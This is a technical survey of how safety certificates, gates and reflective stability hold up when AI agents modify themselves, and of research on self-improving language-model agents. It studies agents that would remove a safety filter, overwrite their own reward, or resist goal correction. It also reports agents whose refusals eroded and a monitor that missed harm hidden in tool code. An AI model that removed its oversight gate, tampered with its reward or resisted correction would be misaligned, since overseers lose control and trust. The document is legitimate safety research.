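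As with a safety filter's code, the model can cover such changes if its state includes the sensor's scale $s$ and its actions include recalibration. With $k = 1$, the closed loop is $x^+ = (1.2 - s)x$, which is safe for any $s$ between 0.2 and 2.2, so a gate could allow recalibration within that range.

The gate's own code is harder to cover, because the model would have to list every route by which the agent could alter it, including through other programs or people it might persuade. An engineer can shorten that list by keeping the gate in read-only memory on a separate computer. The proof then has fewer actions to cover, but it still depends on the agent having no other way to reach that computer, a claim about the physical world that $S$ can't prove.

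## Is keeping a certificate the same as reflective stability?

An agent can keep its certificate without being reflectively stable, and vice versa. Reflective stability concerns what the agent wants. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, given the chance to build a successor or modify its own code, it will only build a successor that thinks similarly in that regard. A preserved certificate concerns the agent's trajectories and holds whatever the agent prefers. For example, an engineer may be able to prevent the agent from changing the gate, but the agent may still want to change it.

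### Four combinations

The scalar system $x^+ = 1.2x + u$ with the safe set $|x| \le 1$ is enough to show all four combinations.

Suppose an agent wants to minimise the total of $x^2 + u^2$. Its best gain is about 0.79, and $x^2$ is a valid certificate for that gain. Any other gain or goal would raise that total, so the agent has no reason to change either. It therefore has a certificate and is also reflectively stable.

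A second agent earns $x$ points per step, up to a maximum of 2, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A safety filter keeps it inside the safe set. At $x = 1$ it can earn 1 point per step forever, which is worth 10 points. Without the filter it could move to $x = 2$ and earn 19, so it would give up almost 9 points to remove the filter. The certificate is valid, but the agent's use of the filter isn't reflectively stable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls such an environment "bubble-wrapped" and describes the learner as agnostic to the filter. The learner's preferences don't matter there because its actions can't affect the filter.

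Without a filter, the same agent leaves the safe set and no certificate applies, but its goal is reflectively stable. It would refuse to adopt a goal that kept it at $|x| \le 1$, because it would lose at least 9 points by its present standards. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, points out that agents with many different goals would preserve them in this way. A murderer might refuse a pill that took away his desire to kill people, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that gave him that desire.

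The last agent has neither property. It earns 1 point for every step inside the safe set, and it has found a way to overwrite its score with a constant 1. If it judges the future by the score it will have then, it makes the change and then has no reason to control the system. With $u = 0$, the state goes from 0.5 to 1.04 in four steps.

A certificate also allows changes that reflective stability rules out. A learner behind a filter could change its goal every day without invalidating the certificate. A gate that accepts any certified policy resembles what Yudkowsky calls a satisficer, an agent that accepts any good enough result. A satisficer will approve a copy of itself, but it may also approve a successor that maximises, so it isn't reflectively stable.

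### Which agents want to keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied what decides whether an agent wants to change its goal. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with the constant 1. They compare three ways of calculating the value of such a change:

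- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by the goal it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current goal, but assumes that its current policy will stay in charge.
- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its current goal and takes into account that the change will affect its later actions.

Suppose the agent expects 0.5 points per step if it keeps trying to win, and 0.1 if it stops caring. With a discount factor of 0.9 as before, the three calculations give:

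| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it to a constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the change is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, that an ignorant agent is indifferent to it and so may damage itself by accident, and that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The newer theorem on realistic agents also covers those that break ties arbitrarily.

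The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy is optimal and a possible successor would act worse after some observation. The agent's beliefs give every observation a positive probability, so the successor has a strictly lower expected value under the current goal, and the agent doesn't choose it. The next policy is therefore optimal too. The argument has the same form as an invariance proof, with policies in place of states. It shows that the set of policies that are optimal for the original goal is invariant under the agent's own modifications.

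The theorem covers only situations the agent's own choices lead to. A successor may act badly elsewhere, for example in a state it reaches only if the motor carries out the wrong action. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

The more serious limitation is that the agent has to be a perfect optimiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider agents whose choices may fall short of the best by up to $\epsilon$. With discount factor $\gamma$, the value such an agent can lose by step $t$, measured from that step onward, is up to

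$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this bound grows by 11% per step and reaches 10, the maximum possible loss, at step 67. The bound grows because of discounting. A modification that destroys all value from step 67 onward reduces the current discounted value by less than 0.01, so the agent may accept it as a small mistake. The set of nearly optimal policies is therefore not invariant, even though the set of optimal policies is.

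Errors of knowledge don't build up this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01, the corresponding bound is 0.2 at every step, because the agent keeps choosing what is best according to that almost correct function. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that not every imperfect agent will deteriorate. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent from outside, so their result supports having a gate.

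### Trust between an agent's earlier and later versions

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) treat reflective stability as a question of trust. They divide an agent into *agent-moments*, each of which makes one decision. One agent-moment *trusts* another, relative to a given set of possible modifications, if it doesn't prefer to make any of those modifications to the other. A set of properties *tiles* if earlier agent-moments trust later ones, where the possible modifications include some that would violate those properties. A desirable property rarely tiles by itself, because every other property that the argument for tiling relies on must persist too.

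The same definition of trust applies between people and AI systems. For instance, an AI system that is content to let people modify it trusts them in this sense.

Earlier research on tiling required agents to prove that their successors' actions were acceptable, which led to the Löbian obstacle. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't derive a tiling result from this. Demski and colleagues therefore study agents that maximise expected utility, which only have to expect their successors to choose well. The resulting theorems concern average utility, so they don't guarantee that every action is safe.

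The agents follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Committing to pay earns the agent \$45 on average. But after heads, an agent that considers only its present situation refuses, because paying would just lose it \$10. Before the flip, that agent would want to modify itself into one that pays, so its way of deciding doesn't tile. A UDT agent doesn't need this modification because it already pays on heads.

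In the paper's model, a policy $\pi$ gives an action for every possible observation, and a self-modifying action forces the policy to take particular actions at other observations. The *effective policy* $\text{eff}(\pi)$ behaves identically from the outside but never modifies itself. For example, suppose a robot uses a soldering iron in the morning to rewire itself to turn left in the evening. Under the effective policy, the robot only pretends to use the soldering iron, and it turns left in the evening because the policy already includes that action.

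The first assumption, *policy fairness*, is that only outward behaviour affects the agent's expected utility $\mathbb{E}[u]$:

$$\text{eff}(\pi_1) = \text{eff}(\pi_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi_1] = \mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi_2].$$

Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because an environment could otherwise simply punish agents for staying the same.

The first theorem shows that UDT 1.1, a version of UDT that chooses its whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The proof compares any self-modifying policy $\pi_m$ with $\text{eff}(\pi_m)$, a policy that behaves identically from the outside but contains no self-modification. Policy fairness then implies that the two have the same expected utility.

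The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses each action separately, so its actions can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice and can't remember its first choice. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth \$4 and pressing green only \$2, so it presses red. But it would choose to modify itself to press green both times.

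The second theorem excludes such cases with an assumption called *policy coordination*. It requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy $\pi^*$, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as the one $\pi^*$ takes. Under this assumption and policy fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did at some observation $o$. By policy fairness, $\text{eff}(\pi^*)$ is as good as $\pi^*$. By policy coordination, the action $\text{eff}(\pi^*)$ takes at $o$ is then at least as good as the self-modification. But that action modifies nothing, which contradicts the strict preference for self-modifying.

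### Why the two theorems aren't enough

Demski and colleagues find neither theorem satisfying. In the first, an agent using UDT 1.1 decides everything in one calculation, so no part of it has to trust another. A powerful agent can't plan like that, and tiling results should allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do. In the second, the agent trusts itself only because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

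A third theorem makes the agent reason about its later decision. Each self-modification $a_m$ may now force only one action $\bar a$ at one other observation, and may not force further modifications. Let $\hat a$ be the harmless action that looks like $a_m$. The proof comes down to

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid a_m] = \mathbb{E}[u \mid \hat a, \bar a] \le \max_{a,\,a'} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a, a'] \le \max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid a],$$

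where $a$ ranges over actions that modify nothing and $a'$ over actions at the other observation. The equality is a finer version of fairness, and the first inequality holds by the definition of a maximum. For the second, the agent has to know that it will choose by the same rule at the other observation, expect that choice to fit with its present one, and value it as highly as if it already knew the action. Forcing the action then gains nothing.

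This agent must know how good its later action will be, even if it doesn't know which action it will take. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They would like to replace the assumption with a realistic account of agents that haven't yet worked out all the consequences of their beliefs. One obstacle is that such an agent's earliest beliefs can be almost arbitrary, so following the commitments it would have wanted to make at the start may be a bad idea. They conjecture some conditions that might lead to a better theorem but don't prove one.

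Demski has since written a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, and describes it in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) as an incremental improvement. In the first paper, self-modifications are a separate class of actions that always work. In the second, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its own computation. This is more realistic, since a real machine could damage its own hardware by driving into a wall. *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (Demski, 2025) traces the paper to a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant about communication between instances of a UDT agent.

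Demski's essay *Coherent Care* (2026) prepares for a further theorem by changing the definition of a decision problem. Under the new definition, a problem may depend on what the agent's decision procedure would do in various situations, but not on its source code. This rules out much of the unfairness that the first paper had to exclude by assumption. The essay also suggests that an agent's decisions should share a purpose. One way to define this is that no other procedure would serve some of the decisions better without serving others worse. This requirement could better justify the coordination assumptions, but the essay doesn't yet prove a tiling result.

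### Does reflective stability protect the certificate?

Even an agent that wants to stay safe and judges changes by its current goals will keep its gate only if it believes the gate prevents more loss than it causes. Suppose a crash loses the agent 100 points and it believes that one in a million of its updates would cause one. It then expects the gate to save 0.0001 points per update, so if the delay from each check loses it 0.001 points, it would rather do without the gate. If the true rate is one in a hundred, the gate saves a full point per update and removing it is a serious mistake.

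The theorems don't help here, because they assume away the errors that make a gate useful. Everitt and colleagues assume agents that choose optimally. In the third theorem of Demski and colleagues, the agent is certain that its later choices will follow the same rule, and it values them as the best available. A gate is at best redundant to such an agent. Reflective stability can protect the gate only if the agent's model of the world includes its own mistakes, at a realistic rate, and the gate's effect on them.

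The agent's goal also has to match the certificate. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 100-point penalty for a crash 100 steps from now counts as less than 0.003 points today, so even a perfect optimiser would accept the crash in exchange for an immediate gain of 0.01. An indefinite-horizon guarantee gives a crash the same weight whenever it happens, so an agent with a stable but discounted goal can still have a reason to violate it.

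Reflective stability can make an agent harder to correct. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers misspecified the original utility function and want to change it, a realistic agent will resist. It might resist a stricter gate for the same reason, even if the old certificate turned out to be invalid. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals under which an agent accepts updates and has no incentive to build successors that would reject them. To cover successors, the theorem assumes that the actions that create update-rejecting successors are known, and these may be hard to list for an agent with access to the outside world.

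### Can a certificate secure reflective stability?

A designer could instead make the gate's integrity part of what the certificate proves. Let $g = 1$ as long as the gate is unmodified and $g = 0$ afterwards, and treat edits to the agent's code as actions. For the scalar system, the enlarged barrier is

$$\tilde B(x,g) = \begin{cases} x^2 - 1 & \text{if } g = 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } g = 0. \end{cases}$$

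The set where $\tilde B \le 0$ contains only safe states with an intact gate. An edit that alters the gate raises $\tilde B$ to 1, so it is never admissible. An intact gate therefore rejects every such edit and remains intact at the next step.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a self-modifying agent whose state similarly includes the models it can represent, its learning rule, and the layer that decides which self-edits to accept. The paper argues that safeguards are incomplete if the agent can change these freely, since it could keep performing well while becoming harder to correct. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise warns that a revised improvement mechanism may relax its acceptance criteria. Requiring $g = 1$ rules out such revisions, but also rules out improvements to the gate unless the designer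 extends the set of permitted gates.

This certificate keeps the gate in place without changing the agent's preferences. The agent that earns points for a high $x$ would still give up almost 9 of them to remove its filter. It might count as trusting its later versions relative to the modifications still available, but only because the certificate has removed the ones it would prefer. Tiling requires the agent to decline modifications that would violate the property, so the enlarged certificate doesn't establish tiling.

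To certify the preference as well, a verifier would have to prove that in every state in the safe set, the agent values keeping the gate at least as much as removing it. It would also have to prove that the agent's goal and beliefs never change in a way that reverses this. Both proofs are possible in principle for an agent with an explicit utility function and a finite list of modifications, like the chess player. If an agent's preferences are only implicit in the weights of a neural network, the verifier has no explicit utility function to check.

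The preference matters because the model behind $\tilde B$ may omit some way of altering the gate. Suppose an agent that wants to remove its gate has a 0.01% chance per step of finding an omitted route. It then has about a 63% chance of succeeding within 10,000 steps. An agent with no such motive could find the route only by accident. If that happens once in a billion steps, its chance over the same period is 0.001%. The certificate is the same in both cases, so a developer would need separate evidence about the agent's preferences to know which risk applies.

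## Do these guarantees reach language-model agents and approved products that keep changing?

Some language-model agents already rewrite their own code, but they do so without invariance certificates. Such a certificate requires a mathematical model of the environment, and nobody has one that covers everything a coding agent might do to a computer or an AI assistant might do with someone's email. Designers of these agents instead accept changes based on test scores. Regulators face a similar problem with products that change after approval, and they also rely mostly on tests.

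### Accepting changes by test score

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with a coding benchmark. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from an archive edits its own program and the benchmark scores the result. The language model doesn't change. The first agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and the best agent solved 50%.

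The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents. Keeping such agents helps the search, but it also means the system has no equivalent of a certificate value, which must not rise when one version replaces another.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. They therefore pool the test results of each agent and all its descendants, and rate the agent by the share of tests passed. Suppose each agent takes 10 tests. Agent A passes 4 and its two children pass 7 and 8, while agent B passes 6 and its only child passes 3. A's rating is 19/30, or 63%, and B's is 9/20, or 45%, so the system is more likely to build on A.

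They prove that a perfect version of this measure would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's choices, assuming that only the final agent's score counts and that every test can be repeated under the same conditions. These assumptions suit a benchmark, but real accidents violate both, because they matter even if a better agent comes later, and some can't be undone.

A fixed test also limits progress, since the search can't detect improvements that the test doesn't measure. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore let the evaluator improve too. The evaluator is an agent, such as a code reviewer, that stays fixed between checkpoints. At a checkpoint, a challenger can replace it only by doing better on a fixed set of examples with trusted answers. The system then deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator. On DeepSWE, another software benchmark,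 the resulting coding agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent produced by a search without the evolving reviewer. The University of Cambridge's announcement, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, describes the work as preliminary.

This replacement rule resembles the handover condition, with the evaluator's accuracy in place of the certificate. If every measured accuracy is within 0.02 of the true one, a new evaluator can be at most 0.04 less accurate than the old one. If the system keeps each evaluator's first measurement, the measured accuracy never falls, so the total loss in true accuracy is also at most 0.04 after any number of replacements. If it instead measures the current evaluator again at each checkpoint, each replacement could lower true accuracy by up to another 0.04.

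None of these scores measures safety. Cai and colleagues likewise define a change as reliably adopted if it increases the expected reward on users' tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improvement could amplify unsafe behaviour if the benchmark doesn't test for it. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no harmful behaviour.

### What SEA's certificates cover

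*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a coding agent that combines self-modification with statistical gates. Its language model is frozen, and only a small adapter and the *harness* can change. The adapter sets how often the agent uses each of several short strategy instructions, such as one to make the smallest possible edit. The harness consists of the prompts, tools and step limits around the model, and each structural change to it creates a new version.

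To test a new harness, the gate runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks and calculates a lower confidence bound on the average gain. It subtracts a correction because the change may alter the data on which the agent is judged. The gate accepts the change if the result is above a small negative tolerance. All the tests share a fixed error budget. SEA's "certificate" records the decision, the measurements and the share of the error budget that the test used.

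This certificate covers average performance, whereas an invariant set rules out particular states. An agent could do better on average and still delete the wrong files on one task. Measuring safety instead of reward wouldn't fully solve this problem, because even with a tiny failure rate, the chance of at least one failure grows over many tasks.

The statistical guarantee is also incomplete. Sengupta builds on published results but leaves open whether they still hold in combination when the agent influences its own data. The correction depends on a constant that someone has to choose, because it can't be estimated reliably while the agent runs.

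The adapter would be easier to certify than the harness. If the agent fails on at most 1% of tasks under each instruction, it also fails on at most 1% under any mixture of them. So as long as the harness and the mix of tasks don't change, testing each instruction separately would cover everything the adapter could learn, much as a certified region covers all the weights inside it.

Sengupta tested SEA on 52 SWE-bench tasks. With GPT-5.5 as the language model, SEA solved 29 with all the learning algorithms turned off and 34 with the full set. With GLM 5.2, the number rose from 24 to 28. But the full set left out the gate for harness changes because the gate took too long to run. When Sengupta ran the gate alone, it accepted no changes, yet the agent solved 36 tasks. Sengupta says this was effectively a second run of the version that had solved 29. The two runs therefore differed by seven tasks,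 more than the gain from the full set, so that gain could be due to chance. The experiment also provides no evidence about how safe SEA would be after the gate accepted a change.

### Does safe behaviour survive self-improvement?

Researchers often measure a language model's safety by how reliably it refuses harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow. In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised the strategies it had used in three rounds of ordinary software tasks. With these notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

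In another experiment, an automatic search for a better coding workflow reduced refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow generated three answers and combined them. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step could favour a more detailed answer over a safer one.

Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. Models that trained on their own data became less safe over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent seemed stable for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It generalized from this that refunds lead to good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed, which a test at round 50 would not have predicted.

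Stored notes also make prompts longer, which might itself affect safety. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents had frozen weights and stored experience only from harmless tasks. In a control condition, they replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful requests the agents carried out in a web-browsing test.

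| Model | Before | With stored experience | With longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The increase in unsafe behavior therefore came mostly from the content of the stored experience, which taught the agents how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Some of the increase reflects greater ability rather than less caution, because the stored examples also helped agents fix formatting errors that had kept them from completing harmful tasks. In a test with household tasks, this explained 39% of the cases where Claude became unsafe. Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse some harmless requests.

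*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-modifying personal assistants with copies that couldn't change. The self-modifying agents failed 43.9% of the final safety tests and the copies failed none, but the researchers had searched for tests that only the self-modifying agents would fail, so these figures don't estimate how often such failures occur. Across all the tests tried during the search, the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, although the researchers were still looking for failures.

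Agents that could write their own tools failed most often. One wrote a tool that removed private information only when specifically asked to. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs but only about 55% of those involving tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, report that 500 steps of self-training reduced refusal rates in three small models from 96–99% to about 70–75%. They tried to preserve safety by identifying a "safety circuit", less than 2% of the model's internal features, and penalising changes to it. They state a theorem that if the measured change in the circuit is at most $\epsilon$, the average probability of refusing harmful prompts changes by at most $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$, for some constant $C$.

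This resembles a certified region, but the bound doesn't follow from the stated assumptions. Training could leave the circuit unchanged and alter the final layer, which turns the model's internal features into words. Then $\epsilon$ would be zero, but the model could still stop refusing. The theorem also needs the assumption that refusals depend only on the circuit. Liu and colleagues tested experimentally whether the circuit controls refusals, but they didn't include this assumption in the theorem.

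### When the old version is no longer safe

A gate that rejects an update usually keeps the old version, which helps only if the old version is still safe. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks permission before every protected action. A new version saves time by storing the result and checking again only when the user's access token changes, and it passes every test. Later, the service introduces delegated permissions, which can end without the token changing, so the agent may keep acting after its permission has ended.

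In 48 experimental runs, language models repeatedly edited programs of this kind, and an archive stored each program with its test scores. After the permission rules changed, choosing programs by their old scores kept an unsafe one in use in 22 runs, even though the archive in each of those runs contained a correct program. When the researchers updated the scores with current tests and let the search continue, no run ended with a program that failed those tests on safety. Three programs were still unsafe on separate tests with new combinations of events.

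In another set of 72 runs, 22 unsafe programs were still in use at the end when the system checked only the program that the model would edit next. When it checked only the program that would run, there were none on the main tests and two on the separate ones.

Sometimes the current program and all its proposed replacements fail the tests. In 14 such cases, keeping the current program never restored safety, but returning to the original always did, because the permission rules hadn't changed and the original was still correct. If the rules change, the system has to check the original too, and pause if no version passes. Even with these precautions, the two safest methods in the main experiment ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of testing.

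### Evaluations that assume a fixed model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety evaluations work only because people use the same model that evaluators tested. If a model updated its weights after every conversation, the evaluation results would gradually become outdated. For example, users often have legitimate reasons to object to a refusal, so a model that learns from their reactions might refuse less and less, even if nobody attacks it. Continuous testing might not solve the problem, because the model could learn to pass the tests instead of learning to be safe.

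In January 2026, the essay said that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. Developers updated them in separate versions that they could test before release. The essay treated memory as a smaller problem than changing weights, because someone can delete a harmful document. But Zhao and colleagues found that agents with frozen weights became less safe even though every stored experience came from a harmless task. In such cases there may be no obviously harmful document to delete.

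A safety certificate for a language-model agent that accumulates memory would have to cover that memory. If the memory counts as part of the policy, every new entry is a policy update. If it counts as part of the state, as the learned parameters do in adaptive control, the certificate's decrease condition has to hold for every memory the agent might accumulate.

The essay proposes *drift bounds*, which would require a new evaluation whenever a model moves too far from the tested version. Scrivens's ball verifier uses the same idea but requires a proven link between that distance and the system's behaviour. For language models, a small measured distance doesn't yet guarantee similar behaviour. The essay also suggests separating the parts of a model that learn from the parts responsible for safety, and acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed.

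### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Regulators already allow some products to change after approval. Since 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might let a program that detects strokes in brain scans retrain on images from new scanners, if the retrained program passes specified accuracy tests. The FDA's 2024 guidance allows plans to include automatic updates.

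The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

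Aviation is more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that are frozen at approval and leaves learning in operation for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in use.

Like a pre-certified region of weights, a pre-approved plan allows updates within agreed limits without further approval. But a plan usually limits the kind of change and the test results, not the weights, so it works more like a gate whose test the regulator has approved. A proof about a region covers every policy inside it, whereas each test under a plan can wrongly approve a bad update. A plan therefore needs an error budget shared across its tests and a safeguard against bio-creep.

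A plan can cover changes that current proofs can't, such as retraining an entire network. Regulators can also require manufacturers to report problems and can withdraw a product, while a proof can't be used to detect that its own assumptions were wrong. However, deciding whether a change fits a written plan may require human judgement, whereas software can check whether weights lie inside a region.

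Both approaches have trouble with a system that changes its own tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* notes that guarantees for one improvement mechanism must be checked again when another replaces it. For a product that worked like the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the regulator would have to approve both the first evaluator and the rule for replacing evaluators.

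A certified region of weights also doesn't cover changes outside the weights. The agents that Zhao and colleagues studied kept the same weights throughout, so they would have stayed inside any certified region around those weights while they became more likely to carry out harmful requests. A change control plan that required new tests only after retraining would miss the same changes. The plan would also have to cover what the agent may add to its memory and tools.
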